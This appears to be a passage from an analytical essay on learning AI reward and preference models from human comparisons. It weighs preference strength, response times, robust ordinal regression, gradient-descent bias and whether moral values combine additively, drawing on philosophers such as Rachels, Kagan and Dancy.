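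The amounts were therefore not pure noise, but the figure is less impressive than it looks, because one model was trained to predict amounts and the other was trained only on wins and losses. A model that had learned only the typical size of an amount might also have had an advantage over the second.

In another, more informative experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as wholes. Training on strength of preference led to the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO, which uses only the direction of preference. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on strength led to the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO did so 33% of the time. Direction was therefore enough in most cases, and strength made the difference in roughly one in eight. The true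 benefit may be smaller, because the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

Full chatbots trained on the real amounts favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of new pairs, compared with 51.1% for those trained without amounts, using ordinary DPO. Both are barely better than chance. When each pair is weighted by its amount, the figures become 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, as one would expect if the amounts shifted training away from polish and towards substance, though the effect is modest.

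Nobody in this study paid any money. Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier research in which the amounts people said they would pay were similar to the amounts they paid. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, shows how researchers can use real money. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide got access at that cost. Someone who values an assistant at $7 should bid $7, because a lower bid could lose them access they would have been happy to pay for, and a higher one could make them pay more than $7. This works for a subscription, but it is harder to see how anyone could sell the correction of a single medical answer.

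Using money as a common scale requires stronger assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a fifth dollar is worth as much to a person as the first. To make annotators comparable, they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This would remove the effect of an arbitrary starting figure, like those in Ariely and colleagues' experiments, if the figure multiplied all of a person's amounts by the same factor. But dividing this way also erases real differences, since an annotator who thinks hardly anything matters ends up with the same spread as one who cares a great deal. Some figures in the dataset aren't in money, because the researchers also tried giving one reference improvement a value of 1 and asking annotators to value the others relative to it.

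The annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs. They also earned bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would enter. Amounts are probably least trustworthy for moral values, because some people refuse to put an amount on them and others judge them by type more than by quantity.

Annotators could instead describe the strength of a preference in words. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers on a five-point scale that distinguished "much better" from "slightly better". Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to train on such grades. The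 method learns a few cut-off points that divide the range of possible margins into intervals, one for each grade. It predicted the strength of new judgements to within one grade about 85% of the time, although this is a lenient standard on a short scale.

Asking raters how much better one answer is than another could separate a spelling mistake from a medical error, which choice rates can't do. Everyone may prefer the correctly spelled answer and still call it only slightly better. But the top grade has no upper limit, so raters may call the preferred answer "much better" whether the other answer's advice would give the patient a headache or kill them.

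### Timing people's answers

Recording how long people take to choose requires no extra effort from them. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and they may keep getting faster as the preference strengthens, well past the point where their choices become unanimous.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, makes this precise by treating a decision as a random walk. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, equal to the difference in value between the options, while noise pushes it up or down. The person picks A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier at +a, and B when it reaches a lower barrier at −a. A more cautious person has a larger a, and so needs more evidence before deciding.

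The model has two useful consequences. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average choice / average decision time = v / a

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a margin of 2av. The second shows that choices divided by time are proportional to the difference in value when the level of caution is fixed.

Suppose a person takes ten seconds on average to choose between evenly matched options. The model then predicts an average of 4.3 seconds for a pair with a choice rate of 99%, and 2.9 seconds for one with a rate of 99.9%. The average choices are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Dividing each average choice by its average time gives 0.23 and 0.35, which have the same two-to-three ratio as the margins, 4.6 and 6.9. According to the model, 100 answers would be enough to estimate each average time to within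 about 0.3 seconds, so they would usually distinguish the two pairs if times were recorded, but not from the choices alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built an estimation method on this ratio. They found that as preferences get stronger, the contribution of choices quickly falls towards zero, while that of response times falls much more slowly. In simulations with 50 questions each, adding response times helped most when preferences were strong and made little difference when they were weak.

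They then fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, and used the fitted models to simulate further answers. A program that used response times as well as choices was better at finding the option each simulated person liked best. The model's parameters came from real people, but the simulated answers followed the model exactly, so the test couldn't show whether real people's answers follow it too.

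The ratio requires average times, but a typical preference dataset includes each pair only once, so a program has to predict the average time for each pair. Its mistakes carry over into the scores. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a training penalty with a correction term that cancels the main effect of small prediction mistakes. They proved that, for scores that are weighted sums of features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the scores when the method uses choices alone, but only polynomially when it also uses times. Their method also recovered scores more accurately in a test based on about 500,000 pictures, but this test again used simulated choices and times.

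Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted a model to 100 choices and the time each took, then predicted another 40 choices. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, a lower error rate than with choices alone. Including decision times also made people appear more willing to wait. Two models fitted to the same choices can therefore give different weights to money and delay, depending on whether they use decision times.

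Response times can also help when people disagree. Suppose six people slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B. A count of choices favours A, although B may have the higher average value. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together can recover the average even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person, as long as they are all equally cautious. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for models that must adapt to new people. On the data about delayed payments, the method with times came slightly closer to the average person's weights than the Bradley–Terry model did. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the relative weights match perfectly, was 0.998 with times and about 0.994 without.

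### Other reasons for a slow answer

Choosing between two sums of money takes a glance, while comparing two chatbot answers may mean reading several hundred words. In the example above, response times for the two obvious pairs differed by 1.4 seconds, and the time spent reading one long paragraph would obscure that difference.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to address this problem. It sorts comparisons into groups, for instance by annotator and text length, and ranks those within each group from fastest to slowest, without using the exact number of seconds. Training then encourages the model to give larger margins to the faster choices. A slow reader's quickest answers therefore count as strong preferences, even if a fast reader would have taken half the time.

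In simulations, ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry method with 61–83% of the data. The simulated preferences had known strengths, so the simulations could also test how well each method recovered them. When a drift-diffusion model generated the answers, the correlation between the true and learned differences was 0.50 for choices alone and 0.56 for choices with response times. The 0.50 correlation shows that choices alone carry some information about strength when a dataset contains close calls as well as obvious ones.

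The method then failed on real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotations per pair, using several signals of preference strength. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a standard reward-model test set.

| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- |
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
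| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Annotator's own grade (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers, and using either was worse than using no signal. Response time correlated with the length of the text (0.47 for a typical annotator) but hardly at all with how far annotators agreed (−0.05 overall). The recorded times also included filling in a form about the reasons for each choice, so a simpler task might give better results.

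Agreement let the model match the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. It can separate obvious comparisons from doubtful ones but, like choice rates, it can't rank the obvious ones by strength of preference. If four annotators all clearly prefer the same answer, the pair gets the maximum score, whether the other answer contains a spelling mistake or a lethal dose.

People also slow down when a choice is important. The drift-diffusion methods mostly assume a fixed level of caution, but someone checking a drug dose may want more evidence than someone checking spelling. Suppose the difference in value is twice as large in the medical pair as in the spelling pair, but people are three times as cautious about the medical pair. Its ratio of choices to time is then two thirds of the spelling pair's, so the method ranks the two differences in the wrong order.

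In theory, a researcher could correct for caution by multiplying the log-odds of the choice, 2av, by the ratio, v/a, which cancels a and leaves 2v². But this requires an accurate estimate of the log-odds, which near-unanimous answers don't provide. Li and colleagues tried an estimator of this type, and it performed less consistently than the simple ratio.

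## Which hard rankings follow from the obvious ones

Easy answers might settle some hard trade-offs even without any information about strength of preference. Each answer limits how much one value can weigh against another, and several limits together may leave only one possible ranking of a hard pair. To work out when this happens, we need an assumption about how values combine. The simplest is the additive model, in which an option's score is the sum of separate contributions from each value. Real values may interact, as the next section explains, but a more flexible model could fit the same answers in more ways, so the easy answers would settle even less.

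### Two easy answers and a hard case

Suppose an assistant's answers differ only in how much they benefit the user and how honest they are, and that we can measure both in points. The additive model then gives

score = a × benefit + b × honesty

The value weights a and b are positive, because more of either value is better. Rankings depend only on the ratio b/a, which is the number of points of benefit that make up for losing one point of honesty.

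People find it obvious that they would give up one point of honesty for five points of benefit, and one point of benefit for five points of honesty. If a is the weight on benefit and b is the weight on honesty, the first judgement means that 5a is greater than b, so b/a is below 5. The second means that 5b is greater than a, so b/a is above 0.2. Any weights with b/a between 0.2 and 5 are compatible with these easy answers.

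Giving up one point of honesty to gain six points of benefit is worthwhile if b/a is below 6. All weights compatible with the easy answers meet this condition, so those answers settle the case. Giving up two points of honesty to gain three points of benefit is worthwhile only if b/a is below 1.5. Someone with a ratio of 1 would accept that trade and someone with a ratio of 2 would refuse it, although both would have given the same two easy answers.

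The two answers settle any trade that offers at least five points of benefit per point of honesty, or at most a fifth of a point. When only two values are involved, answers to easy cases settle only cases that are at least as lopsided.

### Settling a trade-off that nobody asked about

With more than two values, easy answers can do better. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, give the example of someone choosing an office. The commute takes 15 or 50 minutes, there may or may not be a gym, the office has 400 or 200 square metres, and it costs €5,000 or €12,000. The person would rather have the short commute and the extra space than the gym and the low cost. They would also rather have the low cost than the gym and the extra space. In an additive model, these answers mean that

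commute + space > gym + saving

saving > gym + space

If we add the two lines and cancel what appears on both sides, we get commute > 2 × gym. The person must therefore prefer a short commute to a gym, although neither answer compared those two on their own.

A judgement's difference vector lists how much better or worse the preferred option is on each value. The easy answers about benefit and honesty have the vectors (5, −1) and (−1, 5). Belahcene and colleagues prove that a new ranking follows from the known ones exactly when we can build its vector by multiplying each known vector by zero or a positive number, adding the results, and, if needed, adding vectors that improve a single value and change nothing else. These single-value vectors express the assumption that more of a value is better.

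The vector (6, −1) passes this test because it equals (5, −1) plus (1, 0). The vector (3, −2) fails because only the first easy answer includes a loss of honesty, so losing two points means using that answer at least twice. That requires ten points of benefit, and this trade has only three. The opposite ranking, (−3, 2), fails for a similar reason.

The proof relies on Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If we can't build the vector, the lemma guarantees that some set of weights is consistent with every easy answer but ranks the hard pair the other way. No analysis of those answers can settle such a case, because two people could give all the same answers and still disagree about the hard pair.

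Even a complete ranking of values by importance leaves many trade-offs unsettled. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) shows this with four items, which we can think of as qualities of an answer. Suppose someone cares most about accuracy, then completeness, then clarity, then brevity. Weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1. An accurate and brief answer beats a complete and clear one by 6 to 5 under the first set of weights, but loses by 6 to 7 under the second.

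Belahcene and colleagues also allow the worth of a point to vary along the scale, so that the first point of honesty may matter more than the tenth. The model is still additive, but if an option's disadvantage on some value extends beyond the range people have judged, the easy answers can no longer guarantee that it wins, however good it is in other respects. Judgements about white lies, for example, would not imply that a large enough benefit could justify a serious deception.

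### Checking every compatible set of weights

Decision analysts use robust ordinal regression, which Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012) describe in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, to separate settled cases from open ones. A decision maker compares a few options, and the analyst considers every scoring function that reproduces those comparisons, rather than choosing just one. Option A is necessarily preferred to option B if it scores at least as well under all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it does so under at least one.

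There are infinitely many functions to check, so a computer looks for a counterexample. It uses linear programming, which quickly finds the largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. To test whether benefit must win the 3-for-2 trade, the computer fixes a + b at 1 and searches for weights that fit both easy answers but favour honesty, by as wide a margin as possible. It finds a = 0.27 and b = 0.73, so honesty could win. A search for weights that favour benefit gives a = 0.64 and b = 0.36, so benefit could win too. For the 6-for-1 trade, no compatible weights favour honesty, so benefit is necessarily preferred.

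Gilbert and colleagues think a model should make no prediction when compatible functions disagree, but they accept that a model is of little use if it abstains too often. An assistant could abstain by asking the user which consideration matters more. But sometimes it has to act, and then it needs a way to choose.

One option is to sample many compatible functions and count how often each side wins. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (Corrente, Greco and Zappalà, 2024) includes this step. The count depends on how we sample. If we fix a + b at 1 and draw a uniformly from its compatible range, benefit wins the 3-for-2 trade 65% of the time. If we draw b/a uniformly between 0.2 and 5, benefit wins only 27% of the time. Both ways of sampling look neutral, and we can't use the easy answers to choose between them.

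A judgement about strength of preference can be much more useful. Suppose the person says they feel more strongly about the first easy choice (five points of benefit for one of honesty) than about the second. Then 5a − b is greater than 5b − a, so a is greater than b, and benefit wins the 3-for-2 trade. Robust ordinal regression can include such statements as further constraints.

However, the analyst has to interpret them correctly. In a made-up example from the same 2024 paper, a decision maker ranks four regions scored on circular economy, innovation and specialisation, and inserts blank cards between them to show how large each gap is. If the differences between the regions' overall scores must be proportional to the differences shown by the cards, innovation gets a weight of 0.08 and circular economy 0.50. If more cards only have to mean a larger ratio between two overall scores, innovation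 gets 0.61 and circular economy 0.21. Both sets of weights reproduce the decision maker's ranking of the four regions. But they would put two new regions in opposite orders if one were 30 points ahead on innovation and the other 30 points ahead on circular economy.

### Why unanimous answers don't pin down a model

A Bradley–Terry model ranks every case, including those that the easy judgements leave open. If the easy judgements are unanimous, its ranking of the open cases depends on details of the training procedure.

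When a = b = 1, both easy pairs have a margin of 4, and each answer carries a penalty of 0.018. Doubling the weights raises the margins to 8 and lowers the penalty to 0.0003. Each further doubling lowers the penalty again, so no finite weights are best. Statisticians call this complete separation, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains how it applies to the Bradley-Terry model by treating the model as a form of logistic regression.

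The same thing happens when each option has its own score, as chess players do. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that an option that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. In 1957, Lester Ford found that a finite and unique solution exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition. A ranking without upsets can't satisfy it, since no chain of wins leads from the bottom option to the top.

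A few contrary answers would make the weights finite, but those answers would also determine the hard ranking. Suppose 1,000 people judge each easy pair and ten give the contrary answer for each pair. The fitted weights are equal, and the model scores benefit higher in the 3-for-2 trade. If instead 30 people give the contrary answer to the first pair and one person does so for the second, b/a is about 1.57 and the model scores honesty slightly higher. If the contrary answers are mostly slips, the hard ranking depends on which question people answered more carelessly.

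### Where training leads when there is no best fit

Training must stop at some point, even when the weights could grow for ever. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that under gradient descent, the standard version of the nudging procedure that fits preference models, the ratios between the weights settle down even as the weights grow without limit. For models whose scores are weighted sums, the ratios approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible for weights of a given size (the square root of the sum of their squares).

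The update from a pair shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the pairs with the smallest margins produce nearly all the change in the weights late in training. In a dataset of obvious comparisons, the least obvious ones therefore determine the weights.

In the benefit-and-honesty example, the maximum-margin solution gives the two easy pairs equal margins. Setting 5a − b equal to 5b − a gives a = b, so the model ranks benefit above honesty in the 3-for-2 trade.

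Now suppose the researcher's first question had offered ten points of benefit for one of honesty instead of five. Anyone who would accept five would accept ten, so the same people would give the same answer. But setting 10a − b equal to 5b − a gives b/a = 11/6, or about 1.83, which reverses the model's ranking of the hard pair in favour of honesty. The ranking changed because the researcher asked an easier question, even though people's values stayed the same and none of their answers conflict.

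If the researcher had kept the original question and added the new one, the solution would not have changed, because the new pair would have had a larger margin than the others. The result therefore depends on the least lopsided trade in each direction in the dataset, so a dataset builder who is stricter about what counts as obvious will get a different model.

When training stops can also matter. With the 10-for-1 and 1-for-5 pairs, small steps from zero weights first increase a and b in the ratio 9 to 4, which favours benefit. The ratio b/a then rises towards 1.83.

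The model starts to favour honesty when the ratio passes 1.5, which happens only once it gives the two easy answers probabilities of about 99% and 97%. A developer who stopped training when both had reached 95% would have a model that favours benefit, whereas longer training would produce one that favours honesty.

Training may take a very long time to get close to the final ratios. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only inversely with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The penalty falls much faster, so a developer who watches only the penalty would think training had finished. Zhao describes this late stage as one where the weights mostly get larger while their direction slowly turns.

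Soudry and colleagues note that using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, or a lasting penalty on large weights changes the result. Suppose the only easy answer were the first one, which accepts a loss of one point of honesty for a gain of five points of benefit. Gradient descent would tend towards weights in the ratio 5 to −1, so more honesty would lower an option's rank, because nothing in the procedure requires more honesty to be better. A procedure that adjusts one weight at a time would put all the weight on benefit and none on honesty. The theorem covers only simple models and some restricted neural networks, so it doesn't predict how a large language model will rank an open case. It does show that a model can rank such a case confidently without support from the data.

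The maximum-margin solution has some merit. It stays as far as possible from contradicting any easy answer, and classifiers of this kind often work well on new cases that resemble the old ones. It would also make sense if people hesitated over a range of trades centred on their true rate of exchange, because the researcher could then work out that rate from the edges of the range. But finding the edges would require recording the trades that people did not find obvious as well as those they did.

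### Which options the comparisons connect

More answers don't narrow the range of compatible weights if they concern the same kinds of pairs. After a million people have judged the two 5-for-1 trades, b/a could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 5. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, proved a general result of this sort for additive scores. When people make no mistakes, a computer can efficiently learn to predict their answers to further pairs from the same source, but for many sources it can't efficiently recover the weights. A model's high accuracy on new easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that its weights are right.

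Another drawback of close calls is that people answer them almost at random. Ge and colleagues also proved that, with the kind of noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes, no method can learn efficiently from every possible source of pairs, because a source might supply only near-ties.

Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity called connectivity to measure how well a set of comparisons covers the cases of interest. For any two scoring functions, they divide the mean squared difference between the functions' margins on the training pairs by the mean squared difference between their scores on the test options. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two functions under consideration. It is low when two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test options.

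For example, suppose every training pair sets a true, kind answer against a false, rude one, with equal differences in truth and kindness. A function that scores only truth and one that scores only kindness would then give identical margins on each pair. But they would rank a tactful lie and a blunt truth in opposite orders, so connectivity would be zero for a test that included such cases.

Pukdee and colleagues then prove a guarantee about accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly. If the data follow the Bradley–Terry model, then with high probability

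accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

Here k can be any positive number, and C gets smaller as the training data grow. The reasoning is that a model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. A large margin allows for a larger error, and high connectivity keeps the errors small.

The guarantee is weakest for hard trade-offs. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, and the subtracted term is 0.1 when k is 1. The model then ranks at least 80% of the pairs correctly. If no hard pair has a margin above 0.25, we have to use a k of 0.25 or less, and the subtracted term becomes at least 1.6. Because that is more than 1, the formula guarantees nothing about the hard pairs. The model might still rank them well, but its accuracy on easy pairs doesn't ensure that.

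In a simulation with 16 options, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often low-scoring and high-scoring options appeared as the rejected one. Connectivity was low when the rejected options were too easy or too hard to beat. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Rejected options that are too easy to beat cause trouble because the same few bad ones keep appearing, so two functions can differ on the rest and still fit the data.

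These pairs were not obvious comparisons in the sense used here, because true scores ran only from −1 to 1 and even the best option would beat the worst just 88% of the time. The set-up also tied the preferred options to the rejected ones, so when the rejected options were bad, most of the preferred ones were bad too. A dataset that paired excellent answers with terrible ones would instead lack answers in the middle of the range, but the effect would probably be similar. Hard trade-offs often involve such answers, each good in one way and poor in another.

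Connectivity also doesn't depend on how unanimous people are. The two 5-for-1 pairs score well on it because any change in the weights alters the margin of at least one of them. But near-unanimous answers reveal little about those margins.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the idea on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, then tested all the models on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests to an assistant.

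| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and it beat both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, so large margins were not enough. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the gap to subject matter, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety and the test did not. UltraFeedback did best, but it had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. Connectivity doesn't fully explain the results either, because PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and was no less accurate. The table covers only four datasets, and the test labels came from another reward model, so it supports just the modest conclusion that it matters whether the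 training pairs cover the differences that appear in the test. None of the datasets consisted only of easy pairs.

The way developers make easy pairs may cause a further problem. A quick method is to damage a good answer or repair a bad one. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The model fits naturally when the two answers to a prompt come from independent sources.

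### How many values there are

The number of easy answers required also depends on how many independent values people have. It takes two answers to limit one rate of exchange, one from above and one from below. Ten values have 45 rates of exchange between them, so limiting them all takes 90 answers. For 1,000 values, it takes 999,000.

Comparing every value with a single reference value, such as benefit, would require fewer answers (18 for ten values and 1,998 for 1,000), but the limits become looser when we combine them. If a point of honesty is worth between 0.2 and 5 points of benefit, and so is a point of kindness, then a point of honesty could be worth anything from 0.04 to 25 points of kindness. The easy answers would then settle a trade between honesty and kindness only if one side had at least 25 times as many points as the other.

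*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that machines can learn human values only if a few underlying factors drive them. It applies a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations a machine needs to learn from an expert's behaviour. The formula can require more than 20 billion demonstrations with 1,000 factors, and still around 100 million with ten. The post also guesses that with about ten factors, predictions of people's choices would stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons.

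The larger figures don't apply to comparisons, because they count demonstrations of behaviour over many steps. Ge and colleagues found that, when answers contain no mistakes, the number of comparisons needed to predict further answers grows only in proportion to the number of values. So 1,000 values would take about 100 times as many comparisons as ten, which is a large but feasible number. The more serious problem is that good predictions on the same kinds of pairs don't guarantee the right weights. Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, also conclude that learning gets harder as the range of values grows. They derived a limit on the errors of models trained with DPO for a finite number of steps, and checked it on language models.

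As evidence that there are few factors, the post cites research in which a handful of directions inside a language model accounted for most of the effect of preference training. A commenter objected that this doesn't show that goodness is simple. A model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains detailed information about elephants. This objection partly supports learning from easy comparisons, since a model that already has detailed concepts of honesty and kindness needs to learn only how to weigh them.

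Another commenter expected that fewer than ten factors would explain most of the variation in how people rank actions, with general goodness as the largest. Even if that is true, it might not help much with hard trade-offs, because two options that people struggle to choose between may be about equal in general goodness, so the choice depends on the smaller factors. If most of the 150 comparisons were easy, predictions could stop improving before the model had learned those factors. A better test would check whether further comparisons still improved predictions for pairs of options that people rate as equally good overall.

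## Whether a value keeps its weight from one case to the next

The additive model gives each value a fixed weight, so it gives an answer even for trade-offs nobody has asked about. In this model, a point of honesty adds as much at a deathbed as it does in a job reference. If that is false, easy comparisons about job references may tell us little about deathbeds, however many people agree on them.

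Some preferences depend on context. A diner may prefer red wine with beef but white with fish, so neither wine has a fixed worth apart from the meal. The question is whether the weight of honesty or kindness also changes with the situation, or stays fixed, like money, which buys the same amount whatever else is in the shopping basket.

### What an additive model requires

Decision theorists call a group of values preferentially independent of the others if people's ranking of options that differ only on that group stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. The diner's ranking of wines depends on the food, so wine is not preferentially independent of food.

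For a single value such as honesty, independence usually requires only that a more honest answer is better than a less honest one, whether the benefit to the user is large or small. Independence is more demanding for a pair of values. Suppose answers differ in honesty, benefit and how well they protect someone's privacy. Honesty and benefit are together independent of privacy only if a person who would give up one point of honesty for three of benefit when privacy is safe would also do so when it is not. A trade-off learned in one setting carries over to another only if something like this holds.

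The theory of additive conjoint measurement describes when a ranking of combinations can come from adding separate contributions. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey arrived at it independently in 1964. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, extended it to many attributes. If at least three values matter to a person and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive model fits the person's whole ranking, given some technical conditions. One of those conditions excludes values infinitely more important than others, which protected values would be if people meant them literally.

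With only two values, independence is not enough. The table ranks nine possible answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | Low benefit | Medium benefit | High benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High honesty | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium honesty | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Low honesty | 1 | 2 | 5 |

More honesty is better in every column and more benefit is better in every row, so each value is independent of the other. Yet no additive model can produce this ranking. The person ranks medium honesty with low benefit (3) above low honesty with medium benefit (2), so in an additive model the step from low to medium honesty would have to be worth more than the step from low to medium benefit. They also rank high honesty with medium benefit (8) above medium honesty with high benefit (7), so the step from medium to high honesty would have to be worth more than the step from medium to high benefit. Together, these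 imply that going from low to high honesty is worth more than going from low to high benefit. But the person ranks high honesty with low benefit (4) below low honesty with high benefit (5).

The condition that this ranking violates is called double cancellation. For any levels a, b and c of one value and x, y and z of another,

if (a, y) beats (b, x) and (b, z) beats (c, y), then (a, z) beats (c, x)

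Both b and y appear once on the winning side and once on the losing side, so they cancel in a sum. The same kind of cancelling occurred in the office example, where two answers together implied that a short commute mattered more than a gym.

The person in the table has plausible preferences. They put honesty first when one step of benefit is at stake, but put benefit first when the choice is between a very useful answer and one that hardly helps. A researcher who knew only the 3-over-2 and 8-over-7 judgements and assumed additivity would consider the 4-versus-5 comparison settled and get it wrong. Checking every compatible set of weights would not prevent this error, because the researcher was wrong to assume that fixed weights existed.

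Additivity is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it concerns rankings and lets us rescale the numbers behind them. Suppose someone ranks policies by multiplying the benefit to each person by the number of people who receive it. Taking logarithms turns this apparent interaction into a sum without changing the order. Luce and Narens (1983) note that physicists conventionally write such relations as products, and that sums of logarithms represent them equally well. This method works only for positive numbers. If a policy harms each person it reaches, reaching more people makes it worse instead of better, and rescaling can't remove that reversal.

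### Reasons that change with their company

Moral philosophers met the same problem in arguing about killing. In a 1975 discussion of euthanasia, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin (the cases are summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaved no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse, some other factor must explain it.

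Rachels generalises from an easy comparison. He takes a verdict that he expects nearly everyone to share, infers from it that one factor has zero weight, and applies that weight to euthanasia, where people disagree.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the inference from the bathtub cases to all other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he objected that the inference assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.

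One objection is that a different pair of cases seems to give killing a different weight. Suppose one driver, late for work, runs over a stranger rather than brake, while another, equally late, drives past a stranger dying at the roadside. Many people would think the driver who ran someone over did something far worse. If we can infer the weight of killing from Smith and Jones, we can infer it from the drivers too, and we would have to conclude both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

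Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other rule. Suppose an act were as bad as its worst feature. Smith and Jones share a murderous motive, and if that motive were the worst feature of both acts, the acts would be equally bad. Killing could still be much worse than letting die when the agent's motive was only to get to work on time.

Rachels needed a reason to expect the weight found in one pair of cases to hold in the next. Some readers will think that the two drivers differ in more than the killing, or that Smith is a little worse than Jones. Those doubts weaken the particular examples but don't supply that reason.

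The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended a more general view, holism about reasons, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). On this view, a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, borrowing a book from a friend gives you a reason to return it to them, but if you discover that they stole it from the library, you may have no reason at all to give it back to them.

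According to Dancy's holism, a reason's force can change with its context. If so, even if honesty outranks politeness in the cases people find obvious, it may not do so everywhere. Holism would not show that the ranking usually fails, because a feature might still keep roughly the same force in nearly every case that a chatbot or a hospital committee will meet. We would have to examine actual cases to learn how often its force changes.

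### Describing the values more finely

A natural reply to the example of the stolen book is that your reason for returning it was that it belonged to your friend, not simply that you had borrowed it. "Return things to their owners" keeps its force when the friend turns out to be a thief. Perhaps honesty seems to weigh less at a deathbed because we have lumped together two reasons for telling the truth, which are that it helps people make decisions and that it treats them with respect. A dying person may have few decisions left to make, so less is at stake in telling them the truth, although each reason weighs as much as before.

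Dancy resists this move. He distinguishes a fact that favours an act from the background conditions that allow it to do so, and he would put "the book wasn't stolen" among the conditions. The dispute matters less to somebody fitting a preference model, because the model needs the book's ownership as an input on either view.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives a more formal version of the reply. He uses an example that the philosopher Graham Oddie drew from Kant, in which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but the reverse holds for a vicious person. If the value of a situation were the value of the person's character plus the value of their happiness, happiness would make the same difference in both cases, which would rule out Kant's view.

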